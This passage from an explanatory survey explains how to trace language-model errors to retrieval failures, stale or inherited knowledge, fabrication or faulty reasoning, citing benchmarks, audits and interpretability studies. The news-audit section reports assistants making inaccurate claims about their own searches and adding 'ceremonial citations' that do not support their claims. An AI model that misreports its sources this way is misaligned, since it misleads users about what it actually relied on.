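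An error is a retrieval failure only if the system missed the relevant document. Misreading a document is a form of misreasoning, and an answer from the model's weights may be stale knowledge, an inherited error or a fabrication.

Supplying the correct document by hand is the most useful single test, because an error that persists must lie in how the model uses documents. If the error disappears, the cause is less certain. The company's page would probably correct the answer whether the search had returned nothing useful or the outdated directory, and in the second case a developer could blame either the directory or the search. The investigator should also add the page to the original results instead of replacing them, because removing a distracting document could itself improve the answer.

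Answers also vary by chance, so the test needs a comparison. If adding the right document corrects 60 of 100 wrong answers, but asking again with nothing changed corrects 15, the document accounts for about 45 of the corrections.

### Whether the documents were sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated failures of search from failures to use what the search returned. They call the supplied text sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

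The definition doesn't require A′ to be true. A directory that lists the Hestvik Line in Bergen is sufficient even if the listing is wrong, so the label can't be used to detect a false source, but people can apply it without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for checking whether the known correct answer appeared anywhere in the text.

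Joren and colleagues then tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B on three sets of questions. In one set, Musique, each question requires combining two to four facts, and the supplied text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

- **With sufficient text**, the three larger models usually answered correctly. When they failed, they gave a false answer more often than they abstained. Gemma gave many false answers even here.
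- **With insufficient text**, the leading models were still correct 35% to 62% of the time. The other 38% to 65% of their responses were false answers or abstentions.

A model therefore often answers correctly even when a document is missing. It may produce the whole answer from its weights, use them to fill a gap in the text, or guess a yes-or-no question correctly. A false answer to a question with insufficient text also doesn't show that better text would have corrected it. The questions with insufficient text are different from those with sufficient text, and may also be harder to answer. Testing whether better text would help requires adding the missing text and asking the same questions again.

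In one comparison, Joren and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the decrease is welcome, since documents enable more correct answers, but the researchers suspect that any supplied text makes a model more confident. If so, an irrelevant search result can cause a fabrication that the model would not have produced without searching.

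They also examined false answers to questions that the supplied text was sufficient to answer. In some cases the source contradicted the answer listed in the question set, and in others the model had failed to combine the facts correctly. In a substantial number of cases, they found it hard to determine the cause even with the question, documents and response in front of them.

### Documents that contradict the weights

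A model might ignore a document because it contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They took 1,023 items about Czech and Slovak subjects, based on local Wikipedia content, and reduced each to short entries such as a battle and its date. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and fictional versions with invented ones. Nine models then turned the entries into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

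Another model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reproduced its entries. For the 912 items with all three versions, the average scores were 4.49 for true entries, 4.46 for fictional ones and 4.44 for counterfactual ones. An instruction to treat the entries as authoritative hardly changed the scores.

Some individual outputs did show a conflict. Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the true date, despite instructions to preserve every value. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. A true but unfaithful output like "1620" is good evidence that the model drew on its weights, since the date appeared nowhere in the input.

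The small average effect supports only limited conclusions. In many cases the models may have had no information that contradicted the entries. When asked to sort the entries into true, counterfactual and fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time and the smallest ones 33% to 36%, where chance is about 33%. Rewriting entries as sentences also encourages copying more than answering a question does. The larger models sorted the entries better but still scored 4.94 on true entries and 4.92 on counterfactual ones, so at least in this task, recognising an odd claim seldom stopped them from reproducing it.

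The choice of judge affected the scores more than whether the entries were true. The penalty for counterfactual entries was 0.049 points with Kimi as judge and 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed less well with human raters. Kimi's scores were also biased, exceeding those of human raters on a sample of 648 outputs by 0.35 points for true entries but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. That difference of 0.19 is about four times the penalty measured with Kimi, so human ratings of all the outputs might have shown no penalty.

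Judges can also miss details that a model has added from its weights. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models to find every unsupported statement in about 1,400 news summaries. The best had an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 would mean finding every such statement and flagging nothing else. The judges tended to accept true details that were missing from the article, such as a politician's first name, because these matched their own knowledge. A judge could likewise accept a false detail if it had learned the same misconception as the model it was judging.

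### Internal signs of reliance on the weights

An investigator with access to a model's activations can look for signs that the model ignored the documents. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) scores how much the model uses the supplied text and how much it uses knowledge stored in its parameters, then combines the two scores to predict unsupported output. On two datasets, it outperformed methods that rely on only one of these signals. It is based on the idea that unsupported output often occurs when feed-forward networks, which add stored knowledge, outweigh the attention heads that copy from the text. If so, strengthening those heads and weakening the feed-forward networks should reduce the errors.

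In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), Aghzal, Geva and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites and gave it a list of the actions possible on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the list did not include. Because the needed information was in the prompt, these were failures to use supplied information rather than retrieval failures.

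The best of many adjustments to the attention heads and feed-forward networks corrected only 8.9% of the invalid actions and made 2.4% of the valid ones invalid. A probe predicted invalid actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Steering the activations along the direction the probe found corrected 85% of the invalid actions and made 7% of the valid ones invalid. However, steering became much less effective after a minor change to the list's format, so the probe may have learned something about that format as well as about the error. Choosing an action on a website differs from answering a question, so these results don't refute *ReDeEP*, but they suggest that the balance between attention heads and feed-forward networks is an incomplete explanation.

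Even an accurate measure of how much a model relies on its weights would separate only some of the failures in the table. A model that misreads a page and one that accurately repeats an outdated directory are both relying on the supplied text. Relying on the weights is also not an error in itself, since models gave some correct answers when the supplied text was insufficient.

### Locating failures in memory systems

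Some assistants keep notes on past conversations and search them later. These *memory systems* add further points of failure, because the assistant writes the documents that it later retrieves. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, tested four such systems with invented facts, so that the weights could not supply the answers. For each fact needed to answer a question, a grading model made four checks in order and assigned the error to the first one that failed:

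1. **Storage:** does any trace of the fact appear in the notes?
2. **Summary:** do the notes preserve its critical details?
3. **Retrieval:** did the search return the relevant note?
4. **Reasoning:** did the model use the note to reach the right answer?

In one case, the conversation included the rule that a man called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might tinker. The search had returned the right notes, so the error came from what the system had left out when writing them.

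The grader agreed with human labels on 98.4% of 364 classifications, and every disagreement was between neighbouring checks. The systems failed at different stages, and one called Mem0 often failed to store all the details of long descriptions. Questions that required several compatible preferences, such as all the hats someone likes, mostly exposed retrieval failures, while rules spread over several sentences mostly exposed summary failures. Retrieving more notes helped mainly where retrieval was the weak point, as expected if the labels are right.

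Garg and colleagues also tested a system that stores conversations word for word, which rules out storage and summary failures. It did best on questions about conditional rules. It did poorly when an answer depended on several scattered facts, because nothing linked those facts for the search to find, so repairing one stage can make another fail.

The method cannot always identify which stage failed. If a system garbles a fact and then writes nothing, the final notes look the same as if it had never tried to store it, and the benchmark counts this as a storage failure by convention. The order of the checks also affects the totals, because a note that lost a detail might not have been retrieved anyway. A substitution test would put the original sentence about Thorne into the prompt and ask again. However, reasoning failures were rare on most tasks, which suggests the model would usually have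 answered correctly with the right notes.

### News answers from commercial assistants

Companies rarely let outsiders inspect or edit what their commercial assistants' searches return. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the largest audit of these assistants' news answers, relied on the responses and the links displayed in them. The audit was by the BBC and the EBU, an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

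Journalists rated 2,709 responses on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and the separation of opinion from fact. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. 31% had significant issues with sourcing, which journalists rated by whether the cited source supported the claims, and 20% had significant issues with accuracy, which included the accuracy of direct quotations. Outdated information counted under accuracy and was among the most common problems, but the audit gives no separate rate for it.

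The sourcing figure does not estimate retrieval failures, because a response can be true but badly sourced, or can accurately repeat a source that is wrong. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of responses and the other three assistants in 15% to 24%, yet all four had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22%. Much of Gemini's high figure came from how it presented sources, since 42% of its responses contained no link to a specific page.

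The journalists' examples are more useful than the rates for identifying where errors originate. The EBU's companion document, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the examples into codes such as "lack of fidelity to sources" and "out-of-date sources". Comparing an answer with the page it cites can sometimes narrow down where the failure occurred.

| Answer | What the journalists found | Likely failure |
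|---|---|---|
| Copilot wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. | It accurately cited a 2023 article. Sweden joined in 2024. | Outdated source |
| ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in May 2025, after his death. | The cited source contained the correct information. | Ignored or misread document |
| Gemini described US tariffs as covering "fentanyl-related items". | The cited White House page presented the tariffs as punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking. | Misread document |
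| Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla. | RTP had published articles on the subject. | Missed document |

The toolkit codes the first two answers as out-of-date information, although a newer source would probably have corrected only the one about NATO. Copilot also named Francis as pope, but in the same response it gave the date of his death and cited his Wikipedia page for both statements. It evidently had the fact it needed but failed to conclude that he was no longer pope. Misreading is also common when the right text is certainly present. In HALoGEN's news summaries, for example, it caused most of the unsupported statements.

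### Diagnosis without the search log

An audit of this kind can establish that a cited page is out of date or contradicts the answer, but not that the model used the page. Perplexity listed nine sources for an answer about the Gulf of Mexico but referred to only three, and the other six included an article about first-class train seats. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many references as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research without supporting the claims. A model may also have taken a claim from a page that it never displayed. In the NATO case, the model could in principle have produced the answer from its weights and cited the 2023 article because it matched.

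Missed documents are the hardest to confirm. Perplexity's search may not have returned RTP's articles, or it may have returned them and the model did not use them. Checking this requires the search log, because the assistant's own account of the search can be wrong. According to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Perplexity and ChatGPT sometimes claimed that NRK had not covered a topic or that they could not access its content, but then listed NRK links among the results.

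An outsider can still run part of the substitution test by pasting the correct article into the question to see whether the model can use it. If the model still gives the old answer, the search was not the only problem. If it answers correctly, the search may have missed the article or buried it among others. Where the product allows it, an outsider can also turn search off to see what the model answers from its weights. The EBU and BBC did neither test, since they wanted to measure quality, not find causes. They also asked for each broadcaster's own material, which may have changed which pages the assistants looked for.

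In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that one question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled that June. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. False pages on the web therefore don't always lead to false answers. But the products use different models and run different searches, so the comparison cannot show which of the two explains the results.

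The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 questions and found that chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Daily repetition gives some evidence about where an error came from, because a model's weights normally stay the same overnight while search results can change. An answer that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may reflect a new page, but it may also reflect chance or an unannounced update to the model. Asking each question 20 times a day would help rule out chance. If an assistant gave the old answer 19 times on Sunday and once on Monday, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and an investigator could look for a page that appeared or changed in between.

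## Checking reasoning separately from the facts it uses

A model can have every fact it needs and still reach a false conclusion. The basic test for this is to ask the model about each premise separately and then ask the question that combines them. If it gets the premises right but the combined question wrong, the error is probably in its reasoning. However, a fact can be harder to recall in the middle of a chain of reasoning than on its own, so a recall failure can look like a bad inference.

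### The test on a two-step question

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, includes the question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Suppose a model answers "francium", which is element 87. It may have recalled the wrong age, subtracted his birth year (1856) from his death year (1943) and overlooked that he died before his birthday, or had the right age but taken francium for element 86. An investigator can distinguish these errors by supplying part of the chain and asking again.

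| Fault | Answer if the question gives Tesla's dates of birth and death | Answer if the question gives the age, 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls the wrong age. | Radon | Radon |
| The model subtracts the dates wrongly. | Francium | Radon |
| The model takes francium for element 86. | Francium | Francium |

Only the faulty subtraction is misreasoning. In the other two cases the inference is sound but one of the facts is wrong, possibly because of a recall failure. Asking the model for each fact separately may not reveal the error, because it might then correctly answer "86" and "radon".

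Researchers call each step a *hop*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the *compositionality gap* as the proportion of questions where a model gets both hops right separately but the combination wrong. Press and colleagues first documented this gap in GPT-3 models in 2022. The gap also includes cases where the model can recall a fact only when asked for it directly, so it doesn't measure misreasoning alone.

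A model can also answer the combined question correctly without reasoning through both facts. It may complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" only because it associates Ono with the song. To exclude such cases, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) also tested "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is" in *Hopping Too Late*, and discarded the question if a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either.

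### What happens between the two hops

Biran and colleagues used such questions to study where the reasoning fails. They built 82,020 of them from Wikidata and tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they selected several hundred questions where it answered each hop correctly but got the combined question wrong. They then looked for the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon, by copying an activation into a second prompt that makes the model describe what the activation represents.

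The intermediate answer, Lennon, usually appeared in the early layers, at the end of the words "the performer of Imagine". The researchers found it there in 41% to 78% of cases, including many in which the final answer was wrong. The final answer appeared only in later layers. They suspected that Lennon sometimes appeared too late, after the computation had passed the layers that store who his spouse was.

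To test this, they took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and let the model continue. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position of the activation. They counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some corrections may be due to chance. But the result suggests many of these errors were closer to recall failures than to faulty logic.

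In later studies, researchers trained small models from scratch so they could control the training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Their models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding statements that combined two facts about some of the people to the pretraining text raised accuracy on new two-fact questions about those people to as much as 76%, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%.

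Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on an eight-layer model trained on symbols. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from an intermediate result. Running the activations through the same layers twice, called *looping*, largely solved the problem.

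Testing with planted facts may exaggerate the difficulty, though. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine one such fact with one from pretraining.

Recent models do much better on natural facts, even without writing out their reasoning. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, but it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly when the prompt repeated the question and included tables of the possible facts for each hop. It therefore struggled mostly to recall facts within the chain. However, the tables also make the task easier, because the model only has to match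 entries.

Smaller models can fail to combine facts they have been given. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters on prompts that listed three people's birth years and, for each person, who else was born that year. When asked for the birth year of one of the others, no model did reliably better than guessing among the three years. The prompt contained both premises, so a failure to recall facts from the weights cannot explain this result.

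*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes a small informal test of two more recent models. In one group of questions, the answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's international airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question identifies the city less directly than the last. The models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning.

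| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra has almost certainly learned that Einstein was born in Ulm, yet accuracy fell from 62% to 20% when it had to supply that fact itself. So even a strong model can fail on a chain of facts that it would probably get right one at a time. The post suggests that Astra does better than Sol because its architecture uses looping, while OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence.

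### Snowballing

An early mistake can also lead a model to state falsehoods that it would otherwise reject. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, call this *snowballing*. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- whether a number is prime (it always was)
- whether any senator from a certain state had attended a certain college, as in HALoGEN (none had)
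- whether a list of 12 flights connected two cities (it never did).

GPT-4 and ChatGPT both began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, although the number and flight questions take several steps to work out. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%. They then justified their wrong answers with more falsehoods. For instance, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. In a new conversation, it correctly said that 13 was not a factor of 9,677.

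When the researchers asked about the false justifications separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. These figures may be somewhat high, because the right answer to almost every check on the prime numbers was "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would also score well. But the checks show that a single response can combine different kinds of error. The initial "no" about 9,677 was a failed calculation, and the factorisation was a fabrication to support it.

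Asking the models to think step by step eliminated their errors on the senator questions and reduced their error rates to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed falsehood about 95% of the time. In one chain of reasoning, ChatGPT miscounted the flights out of a city and then listed one that did not exist.

Current reasoning models usually think before they answer, so they need not commit to "yes" or "no" in the first word. An error in that thinking can still affect later steps. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that planting an arithmetic error in a partial solution reduced accuracy by an average of 18%. The drop was much smaller for a larger model, Mistral Large, which fell from 97% to 89%. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters solved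 fewer than 40% of problems even after being told where the error was. A model may treat a planted error differently from its own, but these results show that models often build on a false step.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured snowballing in long answers from open models. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model was 1.08 times as likely to make an unsupported claim after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models snowball faster. The larger model's errors did cluster more, but it was less likely to make an unsupported claim in both situations. After a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported one was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these by the ratios gives chances of about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim.

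So snowballing still occurs in moderately sized open models. None of these studies repeated the 2023 test, which checked each false claim separately, on the strongest reasoning models of late 2026.

### HalluWorld

Questions about the real world make it hard to separate reasoning from knowledge, because a model may have learned a premise wrongly or never learned it. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using worlds whose state and rules are fully available to a computer program. It defines a hallucination as a claim that is false in the world being used. The researchers control how much of the world they show the model and which source it should rely on when two conflict.

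The benchmark has three settings. In 33 levels of a grid-based game, the model gets descriptions of rooms, objects and hazards such as fire and floods. In chess, it gets a position reached by playing random legal moves from a real puzzle. In the third setting, it reads the record of a software agent's work in a computer terminal, typically 30,000 to 60,000 characters long. There are 839 questions about the game, 350 about chess and 529 about the terminal, in five categories:

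- **Perception:** what does the current view contain?
- **Memory:** what follows from several earlier observations?
- **Causal inference:** what caused an event, or what will an action lead to?
- **Uncertainty:** is there enough evidence to answer at all?
- **Compound:** what follows from information in several places?

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers from two of the strongest models tested, both with thinking enabled. The chess figures are for the version without misleading information about the position.

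| Category | GPT-5.5: game | GPT-5.5: chess | GPT-5.5: terminal | Claude Opus 4.6: game | Claude Opus 4.6: chess | Claude Opus 4.6: terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 9.5 |
| Memory | 5.9 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Causal inference | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 48.0 | 10.4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1 | – | 23.1 | 3.4 | – | 39.4 |
| Compound | 2.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 9.4 |

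GPT-5.5 could read a game board almost perfectly but got a quarter of the causal questions wrong. Because it had the relevant observations, these errors are good evidence of misreasoning. In the terminal, most of its errors came from answering when the evidence was insufficient, which is closer to fabrication.

The categories describe what a question requires, not where the model went wrong. A causal question about chess also requires reading the board, and Opus 4.6 got 22.7% of the perception questions wrong, so some of its causal errors may have begun with a misread position. Asking the model about the relevant pieces first, as in the premise test, could separate these cases. GPT-5.5's error rate on causal inference ranged from 0.9% to 25.3% across settings, so causal inference is not a single skill that transfers between them.

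Supplying a true premise does not always help. In one level of the game, Opus 4.6 made errors on 42.0% of questions with an accurate notice board and 28.4% without it. So if an investigator adds a fact to a prompt and sees no improvement, the model may still have lacked that fact beforehand.

Thinking increased Opus 4.6's causal errors in the game from 20.1% to 25.2%, but reduced GPT-5.5's errors in chess from 48.3% to 0.3%. Some of the benefit may come from the test's limits, which allowed 16,000 tokens for thinking but only 256 for an answer.

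### Written reasoning as evidence

The reasoning that many models write out can differ from the computation that produced the answer, so finding the first bad step may not reveal why an answer is wrong. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by planting a wrong step in a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. In 27% of cases, the model corrected the error. In others, it carried the error forward to a wrong answer. Sometimes it reached the right answer without mentioning or correcting the error.

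Suppose the planted step is "3 + 4 = 6", the kind of error used in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), and the next step is to double the result. If the model writes "14", it must have used 7, although the text says 6. Someone who read only the text would find the faulty step, even though it had no effect on the answer. When the answer is wrong, a faulty step before it could also have had no effect.

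However, written steps sometimes matter. Models reused the planted error's content more often when they carried the error forward than when they bypassed it. An investigator can therefore test a suspicious step by correcting it, letting the model continue several times, and comparing the answers with those from the unchanged text. If the answer changes much more often after the correction, the step probably contributed to the error.

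### When thinking helps recall

A question does not necessarily require reasoning just because a model gets it wrong without thinking and right with it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) show this in *Thinking to Recall*. They asked Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B two sets of mostly simple factual questions, with thinking on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Thinking made at least one correct answer more likely for every model on both sets. Questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones.

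Part of the benefit came from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase once helped less. Greenblatt found a similar effect on two-hop questions, where adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60%.

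The content of the thinking also matters, because recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect Gekhman and colleagues call *factual priming*. Without thinking, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from its thinking, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking turned off. The model again named Birendra, but it failed when they supplied meaningless text of similar length instead.

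Calderon and colleagues' results also suggest that thinking mainly aids recall. In models designed to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but only 5% to 15% of the facts they did not encode. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that further training can teach models to use thinking more effectively for recall.

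Priming can also cause errors, because the model may recall the related facts wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking against the web. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions could produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when they compared different attempts at the same question. A false answer can therefore come from a factual error in the model's thinking that the final response never mentions.

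*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats recall and reasoning as the ends of a continuum, since most tasks require both. In the Nepal question, for example, listing the kings takes recall and finding the tenth takes counting. For a particular error, an investigator can still test whether thinking fixed the recall or the reasoning. Suppose a model answers "francium" without thinking and "radon" with it. The investigator can turn thinking off and supply Tesla's dates of birth and death. If the model then answers "radon", it could already do the subtraction, and thinking had probably helped it recall the dates or the age. If it still answers "francium", supplying the age would show whether the problem was the subtraction or naming the element.

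## Whether the origin of an error predicts which remedy works

Remedies also provide evidence about origins. If the origins mark real differences between errors, a repair aimed at one origin should fix errors of that kind and fail on others. Supplying Tesla's age, for example, corrects a faulty subtraction but not a confusion about element 86. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, base a procedure for banks and other regulated firms on this idea. They argue, for example, that retraining is less efficient and less effective than supplying documents when a model's data is outdated. Kim and colleagues tested a version of the idea on 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations.

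### The re-elicitation test

Kim and colleagues sort errors by whether the model can answer correctly when someone asks differently. They put trivia and other short factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, without any documents. Each question had 30 paraphrases, which an AI model wrote and the researchers checked for hints. They combined these with three instructions to give only a short answer, and with five settings for the randomness of the output. A question that the model first got wrong then received one of three labels:

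- **Semantic illusion:** at least one attempt was correct.
- **Confabulation:** every attempt was wrong, and none expressed uncertainty.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt was correct, but the model expressed doubt or declined at least once.

The first two can be called recoverable and persistent errors. Neither matches an origin, because a model that has learned both an old address and a new one may give a stale answer that some rewording corrects, and a guess can be wrong every time. The experiment therefore tests whether access to a fact predicts which remedy works. Kim and colleagues expected simple changes to prompts or decoding to fix recoverable errors, and expected persistent errors to need new information.

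Seven of the methods use estimates of uncertainty to find errors. The table shows their average results, with label shares based on ten paraphrases.

| | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Errors the methods missed | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Detected errors they corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

The methods detected recoverable and persistent errors about equally often but corrected the recoverable ones far more often, as predicted. Three other methods, which use external knowledge, corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected and a larger share of the recoverable ones.

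That 20% doesn't measure what a correct document can achieve, because the three methods differ. One trains a small model on evidence gathered by a larger model, another comes from a benchmark for editing stored facts, and the third comes from a study of whether answers respect the user's intent. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether a method supplies the missing fact.

### What one remedy corrects out of 100 errors

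These figures allow a rough estimate of what happens when a developer applies an uncertainty-based method to every error. For each label, the number corrected is the share of errors, times the proportion detected, times the proportion of those corrected. Of 100 errors:

- recoverable: 62 × 0.644 × 0.295 ≈ 11.8
- persistent: 36 × 0.658 × 0.039 ≈ 0.9
- expressed uncertainty: 0.

The method corrects about 13 errors, misses 35, and detects 52 without correcting them. The estimate is rough because it multiplies averages over methods that differ widely, and the best detectors may not be the best correctors. Using the miss rate that Kim and colleagues give separately for the correction methods raises the number of corrected errors to about 14.

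Now suppose a perfect diagnosis sends every detected persistent error to an external-knowledge method instead. At a 20% success rate, this corrects 4.7 persistent errors instead of 0.9, for a total of about 16.5, so diagnosis adds about four corrections per 100 errors. But a developer could skip the diagnosis and apply the external-knowledge method to every detected error. If it corrected recoverable errors at the same 29.5% rate, the total would again be 16.5, and diagnosis would only reduce the cost.

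### How far the labels can be trusted

An error counts as recoverable if even one of many attempts succeeds, so a lucky guess is enough. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of guessing correctly. The chance of at least one correct guess is 18% after ten attempts and 45% after 30, and the full set of paraphrases, instructions and settings comes to 450 attempts. Real attempts at one question are far from independent, so these figures exaggerate the problem.

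Kim and colleagues report that, for the median recoverable error, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%, or about four or five out of 30, so a single lucky hit is not typical. However, a model that picks at random from six to eight plausible answers would succeed about as often. The researchers checked that the rewordings did not make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints but leaves luck as a possible explanation.

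An error counts as recoverable once the model gives one correct answer, however often it fails afterward, so more attempts can only move errors from persistent to recoverable. When Kim and colleagues added paraphrases, between 18% and 24% of persistent errors became recoverable. They therefore treat the persistent share as an upper limit on the facts that the model cannot reach. Labels from ten paraphrases already agreed well with those from all 30.

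Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When the researchers added a prompt inviting the model to say "I don't know", the persistent share fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. But an error no longer counts as persistent if the model expresses doubt even once, so the model may still state the same falsehood confidently when asked the original question.

Kim and colleagues' labels partly guarantee the difference in correction rates, as with the HK+ and HK− labels of Simhi and colleagues. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the difference also appears for methods that don't use rewording. But asking again in other words would correct the median recoverable error about 15% of the time, half of the 29.5% that the methods achieved. A comparison with simple repetition would show how much the methods contribute.

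Finally, assigning the labels requires knowing the correct answer. Researchers know it, but if the operator of a live system knew it, they could just give it to the user. A live system can detect that its answers disagree, but not whether any of them is right.

### What each remedy should do

No experiment appears to have sorted errors by all four origins and tried every remedy on each. One can still infer from the definitions which errors each remedy should fix, and compare those predictions with the evidence.

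| Remedy | Fabrication | Stale knowledge | Inherited error | Misreasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or filter the training text | Only by adding the missing fact | Only by adding newer text | Yes | No |
| Edit the stored fact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Train the model to abstain | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Check the reasoning steps | No | No | No | Yes |
| Supply a correct document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it states the conclusion |

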